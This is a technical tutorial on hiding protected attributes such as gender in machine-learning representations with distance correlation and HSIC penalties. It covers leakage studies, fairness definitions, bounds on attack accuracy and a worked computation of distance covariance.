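# Removing protected information from model representations with distance correlation and kernel independence penalties

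## What the penalty is for and what it means to hide an attribute

Many machine-learning models that make predictions about people first turn each person's data into a *representation*, or embedding, which is a vector of numbers used to compute the prediction. These vectors often reveal sex, race or age even when the input data didn't include those fields. Fair representation learning tries to remove this information while keeping the vector useful for its task. One method is to add a *dependence penalty* to the training loss, a term that grows with the statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute to be hidden. Measures of this dependence include distance correlation, which uses distances between pairs of people, and the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which uses similarity scores.

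Z is the representation, S is the protected attribute (the personal characteristic that Z should not reveal), and Y is the task label that the model has to predict.

### Why deleting the field is not enough

Deleting S from the data can leave enough information to predict it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) give an example from hiring in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They used 24,000 synthetic CVs, balanced between men and women. Each CV has a short biography in two versions, one original and one without names, pronouns and titles. They ran the biographies through nine off-the-shelf embedding models and trained a small neural network to predict gender from each embedding together with structured fields such as education and experience. The network was right 96.9% to 99.5% of the time on the original biographies and 74.5%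 to 80.2% of the time on the scrubbed ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

The leak matters because a scoring model can use it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also trained models on suitability scores that had been biased against women, then compared the models' predictions with the unbiased scores. When the models were trained on the original biographies, their top-100 lists included 90% to 98% of the men who belonged there according to the unbiased scores, but 35% to 47% of the women. Scrubbing the biographies changed these figures to 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women, so a good part of the bias remained.

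Deleting a protected attribute leaves behind its *proxies*, permitted inputs that correlate with it. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give the standard example of ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity in the United States. Proxies can also be much subtler. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés for 30 real applicant profiles, each under 40 different names, so that only the name varied. They then removed the personal data and neutralised the gendered nouns. A simple classifier using word frequencies still recovered the gender of the deleted name for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The most telling word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist that appeared more often in the women's résumés but that nobody would have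 put on a list of gendered words to delete.

Leakage does not always occur, though. When Leininger and colleagues ran the same test on German versus Turkish names, accuracy was 50.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 52.1% for Gemini, about the same as guessing.

### The loss

A dependence penalty needs S during training, which is the reverse of deleting it. The model has two parts. The *encoder* turns an input X into the representation Z, and the *head* turns Z into a prediction Ŷ. Training adjusts both to make this sum small:

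$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss}(Y, \hat{Y}) + \lambda \cdot \text{dependence}(Z, S)$$

The task loss is the usual one for the task, such as cross-entropy for a classifier. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily the dependence between Z and S counts against it. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that at a very large λ the encoder can do best by giving everybody the same vector, which hides S perfectly but is useless for predicting Y. At intermediate values, the task loss keeps the features that predict Y and the penalty discourages the ones that track S. After training, the model computes Z from X alone, so nobody has to supply S for a new applicant.

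Shi and colleagues add a third term that rewards dependence between Z and Y. Other methods penalize the prediction Ŷ instead of Z. *Fair Kernel Learning* (Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues, 2017) does this with HSIC, and *Fairness via Independence* (2024) does it with distance covariance, the unscaled version of distance correlation. Penalizing only Ŷ is enough if the head never changes, but a new head trained later on the same Z can still use the information about S that Z contains.

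### Why independence is the target

Z is independent of S when it has the same distribution in every group. Take any rule that looks only at Z and answers yes or no. The representations that get a yes form some set A, and independence means that a man's Z falls in A exactly as often as a woman's does:

$$P(Z \in A \mid S = 0) = P(Z \in A \mid S = 1) \quad \text{for every set } A$$

So the rule outputs yes at the same rate in both groups. This holds for any rule applied to the vectors, whatever its purpose, including the head trained with the encoder and a neural network that another company fits to the same vectors for a different task.

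It has two limits. The later rule must use only Z, because a recruiter who appends the applicant's postcode to the vector reintroduces a proxy for the protected attribute. The groups also fare alike only on average. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe an employer who interviews both groups at equal rates but deliberately picks unqualified people from one of them, expecting them to fail. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that statistical criteria of this kind protect the average member of a group but give no meaningful guarantee to any individual.

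Removing the correlation between Z and S is far easier than making them independent, but it can leave S fully recoverable from Z. Suppose Z is a single number, always 0 for men, and either −1 or +1 with equal chance for women. Both groups average 0, so the correlation is zero, and a logistic regression fitted to these data gives everyone the same probability of being a woman. Yet the rule "a woman if Z is not 0" is always right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that, for a two-valued S, zero covariance is equivalent to equal group means. Equal means stop a linear predictor from beating a constant guess under the usual convex losses, but a nonlinear one may still recover S. Distance correlation and HSIC (with a suitable kernel) are attractive because their true values are zero only when Z and S are fully independent.

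### Measuring fairness in decisions

Two definitions of group fairness come up constantly. *Demographic parity* requires the rate of positive predictions to be equal across groups:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = 1)$$

The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. If a model selects 30% of men and 20% of women for interviews, the gap is 0.10.

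*Equalised odds* makes the same comparison among people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, S = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, S = 1) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Equalised odds involves two gaps, a difference in true positive rates among the qualified and a difference in false positive rates among the unqualified. Papers reduce these to one number in different ways, so the "equalised odds gap" in one paper may not be comparable to that in another.

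If the representation Z is independent of S, every head that uses it satisfies demographic parity. If Z is independent of S among people with the same Y, every head satisfies equalised odds.

### What "hidden" means

Real training never reaches exact independence, so an attribute can only be hidden to some degree. The natural test is to use an *attack classifier*, a model trained to predict S from the finished representations. Its success should be measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of men it identifies correctly and the share of women. Plain accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. With 90 men and 10 women, always guessing "man" is right 90% of the time, even though the guess ignores the representations.

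For two groups, this score has an exact upper limit that depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the groups' distributions of Z. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The derivation is short. Say the attack classifier answers "group 1" whenever Z falls in a set A. It is right about group 1 with probability P₁(A), and right about group 0 with probability 1 − P₀(A). Its balanced accuracy is therefore

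$$\frac{P_1(A) + 1 - P_0(A)}{2} = \frac{1 + \big(P_1(A) - P_0(A)\big)}{2}$$

The best attack picks the set A that makes the difference P₁(A) − P₀(A) as large as possible, and that largest difference is the total variation distance:

$$\text{best possible balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove the same result in terms of the smallest possible error.

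The formula also converts an attack's accuracy into a lower bound on the distance. In the scrubbed CVs, the strongest attack identified 83.0% of men and 77.4% of women, a balanced accuracy of 80.2%. So the TV between men's and women's applications, as the network received them, is at least 0.604, within a small sampling error. The true distance could be larger, because a better attack might identify more applicants correctly. For the same reason, a successful attack proves that information is present, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is absent.

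TV also limits unfairness. A head accepts the people whose Z falls in some set, so its demographic parity gap cannot exceed TV, a bound that appears in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses a closely related inequality, that the TV between two groups' predictions is never larger than the TV between their representations. If TV is 0.05, no attack can exceed 52.5% accuracy and no head can have a gap above five percentage points. The worst case can occur in practice. An employer who used the attack classifier on the scrubbed CVs as a hiring rule, inviting everyone it labels a man, would invite 83.0% of men and 22.6% of women, a gap of 60.4 percentage points.

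### Fair decisions and secrecy are different aims

People want a low-dependence representation for two quite different reasons, and a method can succeed at one while failing completely at the other.

The modest aim is fair decisions by the model's own head. For this, Z may contain S as long as the head does not act on it. For example, suppose Z has two coordinates, one independent of S and the other equal to S, and the head reads only the first. The demographic parity gap is zero and the attack accuracy is 100%. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) builds something like this. It splits the embedding in two, uses HSIC to reduce dependence on S in the half that the head reads, and raises dependence in the other half so that it can hold the information about S. This is a sensible design for fair classification, but anyone who received the whole embedding could easily recover S.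 The modest aim is simple to check by measuring the head's gap on fresh data.

Secrecy is the harder aim because S has to stay hidden from anyone who later holds the representation, whatever classifier they train. He and colleagues describe a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings may also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, and so a past invasive treatment. Another hospital in the project could train a classifier on its own patients, whose tube status it knows from its records, and apply it to everyone else's embeddings. Secrecy has to be judged by the TV, or a trustworthy upper bound on it, because a small gap in the collapsed-lung detector's decisions is no evidence about whether the attribute is hidden. Chouldechova and Roth warn that a later user may recover the attribute just by using a more powerful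 model than the one that hid it.

A penalty also cannot completely hide an attribute that is correlated with the diagnosis. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, so a representation that predicts collapsed lungs well will reveal something about whether a tube is present.

Honest reuse falls between the two aims: somebody freezes the encoder and trains a new head with no fairness penalty and no interest in S. Shi and colleagues design for this case. It is less demanding than secrecy because nobody is trying to recover the attribute, but it is not safe by default. If the new labels are biased, as in the CV scores, whatever remains of S in Z will help predict them, and ordinary training will use it. Cerrato and colleagues argue that better-understood methods may currently be preferable when fair decisions are the only goal, which leaves representations that other people can safely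 reuse as the field's main advantage.

### Where the idea came from

Zemel and colleagues described this advantage at the start. They imagined an impartial party that produces a "sanitized" representation and a vendor who may build any classifier on top of it. Their model assigned each person a set of probabilities over a number of prototypes, and the loss included the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype. Because their classifier was linear in those probabilities, equal averages gave the two groups equal average predictions. Equal averages don't guarantee this for a nonlinear classifier, for the same reason that zero correlation is too weak a condition.

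Later penalties compared whole distributions. The Variational Fair Autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues published in 2016, matched the groups with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two distributions. In 2017 Pérez-Suay and colleagues used HSIC to penalise predictions that depend on S and to find low-dimensional features with little dependence on S. HSIC can handle several protected attributes at once.

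Adversarial training developed alongside these and replaces the formula with a second network, which learns to predict S from Z while the encoder learns to make it fail. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, call it unstable and sometimes counter-productive. A weak second network can also miss information that a stronger one would find. These problems made a penalty computed directly from the data appealing.

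Liu and colleagues proposed distance covariance and believed they were the first to apply it to fair representations. Their formula compares probability densities directly and differs from the standard statistical definition. They trained their encoder to reconstruct its input, without task labels. Shi and colleagues used the standard definition and trained the encoder together with the head.

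## Deciding which independence to ask for

Someone who adds a dependence penalty must first decide what should be independent of what. The penalty can apply to the predictions or to the representation, to everyone at once or only among people with the same label, and to one protected attribute or several. These choices determine what a penalty of zero would guarantee.

### Predictions or the representation

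Independence of Z from S carries over to every head's predictions, but independent predictions guarantee nothing about Z. Suppose an admissions test gives every man 5 extra points for reasons unrelated to ability. The score is T = Q + 5S, where S is 1 for men and 0 for women, and ability Q is independent of S. Other fields in the application reveal S. Two models can then predict Q perfectly:

- The encoder outputs both T and S, and the head computes T − 5S.
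- The encoder computes T − 5S itself and outputs only the result.

Both models make the same predictions, so a penalty on Ŷ is zero for both. But a new head could read S directly from the first encoder's output and could get no information about S from the second's. A penalty on predictions can make it useful for the encoder to keep S, because correcting a score for a group difference requires using group membership.

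When the head will never change and nobody else will receive Z, penalising predictions has two advantages. The prediction is often a single number, so its dependence on S is easier to estimate than that of a vector with hundreds of coordinates, and the encoder keeps more freedom. If somebody might train a new head or share the vectors, the penalty belongs on Z. Shi and colleagues penalised Z and tested whether the effect persisted after they replaced the head. The penalty should also apply to the exact layer that people will reuse, because it does not protect earlier layers.

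For predictions, one can also ask only that each group have the same average. This is equivalent to independence for a yes-or-no decision but weaker for a score. For example, if men's scores are normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and women's have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off at 65 selects 6.7% of the men and 0.1% of the women. In *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019) chose equal averages, using HSIC with a linear kernel on the predictions. This made the mathematics much simpler, but they warned that the top 10% of predicted earners could still all have the same gender.

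### Everyone, or people with the same label

Demographic parity requires *marginal* independence, across the whole population, while equalised odds requires *conditional* independence, among people with the same label Y. When Y is binary, the simplest conditional penalty measures dependence separately among the positives and the negatives and adds the two values. *Fairness via Independence* (Huang and Liu, 2024), originally titled *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, uses conditional distance covariance, which compares people with similar labels and so also works when Y takes many values.

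The two targets conflict when Y and S are associated. Take β as the base-rate gap, with its sign:

$$\beta = P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0)$$

If Z is independent of S given Y, then S affects the distribution of Z only through the mix of positives and negatives in each group. So for any set A of representations,

$$P(Z \in A \mid S=1) - P(Z \in A \mid S=0) = \beta\,\big[P(Z \in A \mid Y=1) - P(Z \in A \mid Y=0)\big]$$

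Marginal independence makes the left side zero. If β is not zero, the bracket must then be zero for every A, so Z carries no information about Y either. A useful representation can therefore satisfy at most one of the two conditions exactly.

By the same equation, a head that satisfies equalised odds has a demographic parity gap equal to the base-rate gap times the difference between its true and false positive rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the demographic parity gap is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points.

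Huang and Liu's results show this pattern. They trained classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, with gender as the protected attribute. The conditional penalty on predictions cut the equalised odds gap from 20.5 points to 0.3, but only reduced the demographic parity gap from 39.7 points to 24.4. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.3%. Their marginal penalty produced similar gaps of 0.6 and 24.1 points, so at the weight they used it was still far from demographic parity, its target.

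The choice between marginal and conditional independence depends largely on whether the labels are trustworthy. If Y is biased, like the CV scores that underrated women, a conditional penalty allows the representation to keep that bias as if it were a real difference between the groups. A marginal penalty suppresses the biased difference, but it also suppresses real ones, such as a higher rate of disease in one group, which forces some prediction error.

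### What the label already gives away

For secrecy, the choice depends on what the holder of Z already knows. He et al. separate two ways of inferring S. *Imputation* uses the task label alone. In their 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 39% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a chest tube, compared with 1% of the rest, so the diagnosis alone helps predict the tube. *Conditional leakage* is the extra information that the embedding gives about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

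AUROC measures the probability that an attack scores a random image with a tube higher than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5. Using the diagnosis alone gives ½ + |β|/2, which is 0.886 here because β is about 0.77. An attack that beats 0.886 shows conditional leakage, but one that falls short doesn't rule it out.

Their main method for removing S, LEACE, is linear. It changes finished embeddings as little as possible while giving the groups with and without a tube equal means, a condition called *linear guardedness*. He and colleagues prove a linear version of the conflict above. When Y and S are associated, the two groups can have equal means both overall and within each diagnosis only if the mean embedding is also the same for both diagnoses, which removes the linear signal for the task.

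Their X-ray figures show why. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A score that averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube, would therefore average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. To make these two averages equal while keeping the diagnoses equally far apart, LEACE must lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77 relative to other patients with the same diagnosis, so the average score within each diagnosis now depends on the tube, which it didn't before.

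In general, let q be the share of people with Y = 1. For each label y, let c_y be the covariance between Z and S among people with that label, ρ_y the share of them with S = 1, and μ_y their mean representation. If the overall covariance between Z and S is zero, then

$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -\,q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The right side is nonzero whenever Y and S are associated and the two labels have different mean representations, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero.

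He and colleagues also built a task-conditional version of LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis instead. They compared the two on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. All the figures are AUROCs on new patients:

| Embeddings | Tube attack, all patients | Tube attack, same diagnosis | Linear lung detector | Neural lung detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
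| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who only compared the attack on all patients with what the diagnosis alone would score would have missed this leak, because the attack scored lower. LEACE also badly damaged the linear detector, mainly for treated patients. The detector ranked a treated collapsed lung above an image with neither condition about 95% of the time before LEACE and about 61% afterwards. The task-conditional version leaked about as much within each diagnosis but avoided most of this damage.

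Most of the remaining leakage comes from using a linear method against a neural attack, not from the conflict between the two targets. A cleaner test fitted each method on the embeddings to be released, so that its guarantee held exactly, and used a linear attack that was given the diagnosis. After LEACE, this attack reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After the task-conditional version, it reached only 0.502 and 0.483. The leak that the theorem predicts does appear in these data, but it is small.

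Results on CelebA were similar. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the attribute to hide, with four image models. After LEACE, attacks given the task label still averaged 0.860 to 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. Attacks without the label differed by only 0.003 on average, because most of the pairs were weakly associated. The task-conditional version reduced the damage to linear classifiers mainly in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, and its overall benefit was not significant under the test the researchers had fixed in advance. So the choice of target matters most when Y and S are strongly associated.

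None of these experiments tests a penalty that seeks full independence, such as distance correlation or HSIC. He and colleagues cover such methods only in theory. If Z is fully independent of S, an attacker who has only Z learns nothing about S. But by the argument above, if Y and S are associated and such a Z is useful for predicting Y, an attacker who also knows Y can learn more about S from Z and Y together than from Y alone.

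Z can be independent of S and still reveal S to someone who knows Y, even when Y and S are unrelated. Suppose Y and S are independent fair coin flips, and Z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Z alone gives no information about S, but Z and Y together determine it exactly. A hospital that shares diagnoses along with its embeddings should therefore use a conditional penalty and test it with an attack that uses the diagnosis as an input.

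### One attribute or several

Two variables can each be independent of a protected attribute and still determine it jointly. Let A and B be independent standard normal variables, and let S = sign(AB), so S is +1 when A and B have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Whatever the value of A, B is equally likely to be positive or negative, so S is equally likely to be +1 or −1. S is therefore independent of A and, by symmetry, of B. If Z = (A, B), a penalty that checks each coordinate separately is zero, but an attack on the whole vector can always recover S.

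The same thing can happen with the protected attributes. Now let A be age and B income, each measured from its average, and suppose a model invites exactly the people for whom AB is positive. It invites half of the older people, half of the younger people, half of the high earners and half of the low earners, but every older high earner and no older low earner. Separate penalties for age and income are both zero. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) address this problem, known as *fairness gerrymandering*, with two penalties computed on the attributes together.

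One is joint distance covariance, an existing measure. Lee and colleagues apply it to predictions, but it works the same way for Z:

$$\mathrm{JdCov}^2(Z, S_1, \dots, S_d) = \sum_{k} \mathrm{dCov}^2(Z, S_k) + \sum_{k<l} \mathrm{dCov}^2(S_k, S_l) + \zeta$$

Separate penalties would measure the first sum. The second sum measures how the protected attributes depend on each other, which training can't change. The last term, ζ, covers dependence that involves three or more variables at once. If we code age (older or younger), earnings (high or low) and invitation (invited or not) each as +1 or −1 in the invitation example, every pairwise term is 0 and ζ is 1.

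The drawback is that the joint measure is zero only if the protected attributes are also independent of one another. Lee and colleagues saw this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, where age is associated with ethnicity. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 40 cut the joint measure from 0.0236 to 0.0060. At higher weights, the measure fell no further and the differences between groups' predictions began to grow slightly.

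Their alternative puts all the attributes into one vector and computes the ordinary distance covariance between that vector and the predictions. This covariance can reach zero even when the attributes are related. In the invitation example, its squared value is about 0.29. If the predictions are independent of the whole vector, they are also independent of each attribute and of every combination of attributes.

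Neither penalty was always better. On COMPAS, with sex, ethnicity and age protected, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.6% with the joint version and to 63.2% with the single-vector version, at similar fairness. On 100,000 motor insurance policies, where sex and region were unrelated, the single-vector version predicted claims better. The single-vector version is the safer default because its penalty can reach zero.

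Protecting combinations of attributes is harder than protecting one. In Huang and Liu's CelebA experiment, the marginal penalty left an equalised odds gap of 8.1 points when protecting gender and youth together, compared with 0.6 for gender alone. Accuracy with both protected fell to 77.5%. Combining attributes also quickly makes groups small. Lee and colleagues had only 71 people over 65 in their COMPAS training data, and differences persisted among the oldest and youngest defendants in some groups.

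### Continuous or categorical attributes

Distance covariance and HSIC accept both kinds of attribute, but the numbers used to represent S affect how much weight the penalty gives to different groups. For a two-valued attribute, 0 and 1 are enough. Numbering four ethnic groups from 1 to 4 would put group 1 three times as far from group 4 as from group 2. Distance covariance would still be zero only under independence, but when it is above zero, it would arbitrarily give some differences between groups more weight than others. *One-hot coding* avoids this by giving each group its own coordinate, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so all groups are equally far apart.

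Merging groups discards the distinctions between them. When Lee and colleagues reduced ethnicity on COMPAS to Caucasian or not, the penalty narrowed the gap between those two groups but left differences among the merged groups. A small group that is kept separate may still have little effect on the penalty. For the same difference between two groups' representations, squared distance covariance is about 640 times smaller when one group makes up 1% of the data than when each makes up half.

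Continuous attributes such as age don't need to be split into bands. Splitting discards information, so a representation can be independent of the age band and still reveal age within it. Lee and colleagues trained on exact age but measured fairness across three bands, so their measure would miss differences within a band.

The penalty also depends on the units of the protected attribute. Measuring age in months instead of years multiplies squared distance covariance by 12, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by 12. Distance correlation removes this dependence for a single attribute, but not for several combined in one vector. If the vector contains age and ethnicity, two people 30 years apart in age are at distance 30 if they belong to the same ethnic group and 30.03 if they don't, so ethnicity has little effect unless age is rescaled. HSIC also depends on the scale of S and on the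 choice of kernel, as Li and colleagues point out.

| Situation | Choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent head, Z stays private | Penalise the predictions | Z may still reveal S |
| New heads, or shared vectors | Penalise Z at the layer people will use | Earlier layers may reveal S |
| Biased labels, or demographic parity is the goal | Marginal independence | Loses accuracy when base rates differ |
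| Trusted labels, or recipients who know Y | Conditional independence | Y itself still reveals something about S |
| Several protected attributes | One penalty on the combined vector | Small combined groups; mismatched scales |
| Unordered categories | One-hot coding | Rare groups count for little |
| Age or income | Keep it continuous and rescale it | Units change the effective penalty weight |

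## Computing distance covariance and distance correlation

Distance covariance compares people in pairs. It is large when pairs who are unusually far apart in Z also tend to be unusually far apart in S. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced it for vectors of any length, so Z can have hundreds of coordinates while S has one.

### From pairwise distances to one number

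Pick three people independently, with values (Z, S), (Z′, S′) and (Z″, S″), and write |Z − Z′| for the straight-line distance between two vectors. The squared distance covariance is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,S) = E\big[|Z-Z'|\,|S-S'|\big] + E|Z-Z'|\;E|S-S'| - 2\,E\big[|Z-Z'|\,|S-S''|\big]$$

The first term is the expected product of the two distances for the same pair, and the second is the product of the expected distances. The third uses one person's distance in Z to a second person and distance in S to a third. If Z and S are independent, all three expectations equal E|Z − Z′| · E|S − S′|, and the total is zero because the third is subtracted twice. Székely and Rizzo (2010) derived this form in *Brownian distance covariance*. It requires only that the average distances be finite.

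For n people, the calculation has four steps:

1. Put the distances between all pairs of representations in an n × n matrix a, and the distances between their protected attributes in a matrix b.
2. *Double-centre* both matrices. From each entry, subtract its row mean and its column mean, then add the mean of the whole matrix. Call the results A and B.
3. Multiply matching entries and average over all n² positions:

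$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}$$

4. To get the distance correlation, normalise and take the square root:

$$\mathrm{dCor}(Z,S) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,Z)\;\mathrm{dCov}^2(S,S)}}}$$

The quantity dCov²(Z, Z) is the squared *distance variance* of Z. If everybody has the same Z or the same S, the denominator is zero and the distance correlation is defined to be 0.

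Centring matters because an outlier is far from people in every group. After centring, a positive entry means that two people are further apart than expected from their average distances to everyone else. Huang and Liu write this step as a few matrix products, which a computer can run in parallel.

### A worked example

In a population of four equally likely types, the two with S = 0 have z = 0 and z = 2, and the two with S = 1 both have z = 1. The mean of z is 1 in each group, so the ordinary covariance between z and S is 0. Yet a rule that predicts S = 0 when |z − 1| is above 0.5, and S = 1 otherwise, is always right.

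With the types in that order, the distance matrices are

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 0&2&1&1\\ 2&0&1&1\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row means of a are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and its overall mean is 0.75. Every row of b has mean 0.5. Double centring gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1.25&0.75&0.25&0.25\\ 0.75&-1.25&0.25&0.25\\ 0.25&0.25&-0.25&-0.25\\ 0.25&0.25&-0.25&-0.25 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5&-0.5&0.5&0.5\\ -0.5&-0.5&0.5&0.5\\ 0.5&0.5&-0.5&-0.5\\ 0.5&0.5&-0.5&-0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

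The products in the top-left block, where both types have S = 0, sum to 0.5. The eight mixed pairs add 0.125 each, or 1 in total, and the bottom-right block adds another 0.5. The total is 2, and dividing by 16 gives a squared distance covariance of 0.125. The three-person formula gives the same value, 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.125.

The squared entries of A average 5/16 = 0.3125, and those of B average 0.25. The squared distance correlation is therefore 0.125 / √(0.3125 × 0.25) = 0.447, and the distance correlation is its square root, 0.67.

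These values are exact because the four types make up the whole population. The same steps applied to a sample give an estimate, which can be poor for small batches.

Here Z contains all the information about S even though the distance correlation is 0.67, so the value should not be read as the fraction of information present. In a sample, distance correlation reaches 1 only if one variable is a shifted, rotated or reflected, and rescaled copy of the other, which is a much stronger condition than being able to work out S from Z.

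Papers also differ in whether they take square roots. Shi and colleagues use "DC" for the squared distance covariance, while some training losses use the ratio (here 0.447) without taking its square root. A reported value of 0.01 could therefore mean a distance correlation of 0.01 or 0.1.

### Why only independence gives zero

The three-person formula shows that independence gives zero, and the original definition, which compares *characteristic functions*, explains why nothing else does. The characteristic function of Z at frequency t is the average of $e^{i\langle t,Z\rangle}$, which combines the averages of two waves, cos⟨t, Z⟩ and sin⟨t, Z⟩. In the example, cos(πz) is 1 at z = 0 and z = 2 but −1 at z = 1, so its average is 1 in one group and −1 in the other, even though the average of z is the same in both. Together, the averages at all frequencies completely determine a distribution.

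If Z has m coordinates and S has r, the definition is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,S) = \int \frac{|f_{Z,S}(t,s) - f_Z(t)f_S(s)|^2}{c_m c_r\,|t|^{m+1}|s|^{r+1}}\,dt\,ds$$

where f denotes a characteristic function and c_m and c_r are constants. Z and S are independent exactly when the joint function f_{Z,S} equals the product f_Z f_S at every frequency. The integrand is never negative and the weight is always positive, so any difference between the two makes the integral positive.

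The weight is what turns waves into distances. Expanding the square produces cosines of differences such as Z − Z′, and Székely and colleagues use the identity

$$\int \frac{1-\cos\langle t,x\rangle}{|t|^{m+1}}\,dt = c_m|x|$$

to replace each one with a distance.

The weight also has an infinite total. Székely and colleagues show that if the total were finite, shrinking both variables towards zero would make the normalised measure approach the square of the ordinary correlation. The measure could then be almost zero for dependent variables like those in the example.

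### Two groups and energy distance

When S has two values, distance covariance reduces to a comparison of the groups. Let p be the share of people with S = 1. Write D₀₁ for the average distance in Z between people from different groups, and D₀₀ and D₁₁ for the average distances between two independent draws from the same group. The *energy distance* between the groups is

$$\mathcal{E} = 2D_{01} - D_{00} - D_{11}$$

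It is zero only if Z has the same distribution in both groups. To connect it with distance covariance, note that |S − S′| is 1 for a mixed pair and 0 otherwise. The three expectations in the pairwise formula are then

$$\begin{aligned}
E\big[|Z-Z'|\,|S-S'|\big] &= 2p(1-p)D_{01}\\
E|Z-Z'|\;E|S-S'| &= 2p(1-p)\big[p^2D_{11} + 2p(1-p)D_{01} + (1-p)^2D_{00}\big]\\
E\big[|Z-Z'|\,|S-S''|\big] &= p(1-p)\big[D_{01} + pD_{11} + (1-p)D_{00}\big]
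\end{aligned}$$

Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,S) = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathcal{E}$$

In the example, D₀₁ = 1, D₀₀ = 1 and D₁₁ = 0, so the energy distance is 1 and the squared distance covariance is 2 × 1/16 = 0.125, as before.

The factor in front causes the 640-fold drop for a 1% minority mentioned earlier. Normalising reduces the drop because the distance variance of S is 2p(1 − p), which cancels one factor of p(1 − p) in the squared distance correlation. If the energy distance and the distance variance of Z stay the same, going from equal groups to a 1% minority cuts squared distance correlation by a factor of about 25.

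### The scale problem

If the encoder multiplies every z in the example by 0.01, all distances in Z shrink a hundredfold and squared distance covariance falls from 0.125 to 0.00125. S is no harder to recover, because the rule "S = 0 if |z − 0.01| is above 0.005" is still always right. The head can multiply its weights by 100 and make the same predictions. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the representation without hiding S.

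Normalising fixes this particular problem because shrinking Z reduces the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the distance correlation stays at 0.67. But if the code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, the problem returns once Z is small enough.

Distance correlation can also fall when the encoder adds irrelevant variation. In the example, the encoder could give each person a second coordinate that is −50 or +50 with equal probability and unrelated to z or S. This coordinate would dominate the distances and lower the distance correlation from 0.67 to 0.05, even though the first coordinate would still reveal S perfectly.

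Fixing the variance of each coordinate at 1 before measuring dependence removes much of this effect. In the two-coordinate example, it raises the distance correlation from 0.05 to 0.46. It also prevents simply shrinking a coordinate, but outliers can account for nearly all of the variance. If one person in 10,000 is 100 units from everyone else on a coordinate, its variance is about 1 even when the other 9,999 are very close together.

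Shi and colleagues clip every coordinate to the range from −10 to 10, which limits how large distances can get but does not stop Z from shrinking. Their extra reward for dependence between Z and Y discourages shrinking, since the reward also gets smaller as Z shrinks. Shrinking Z lowers the combined terms only when the weighted penalty is larger than the weighted reward.

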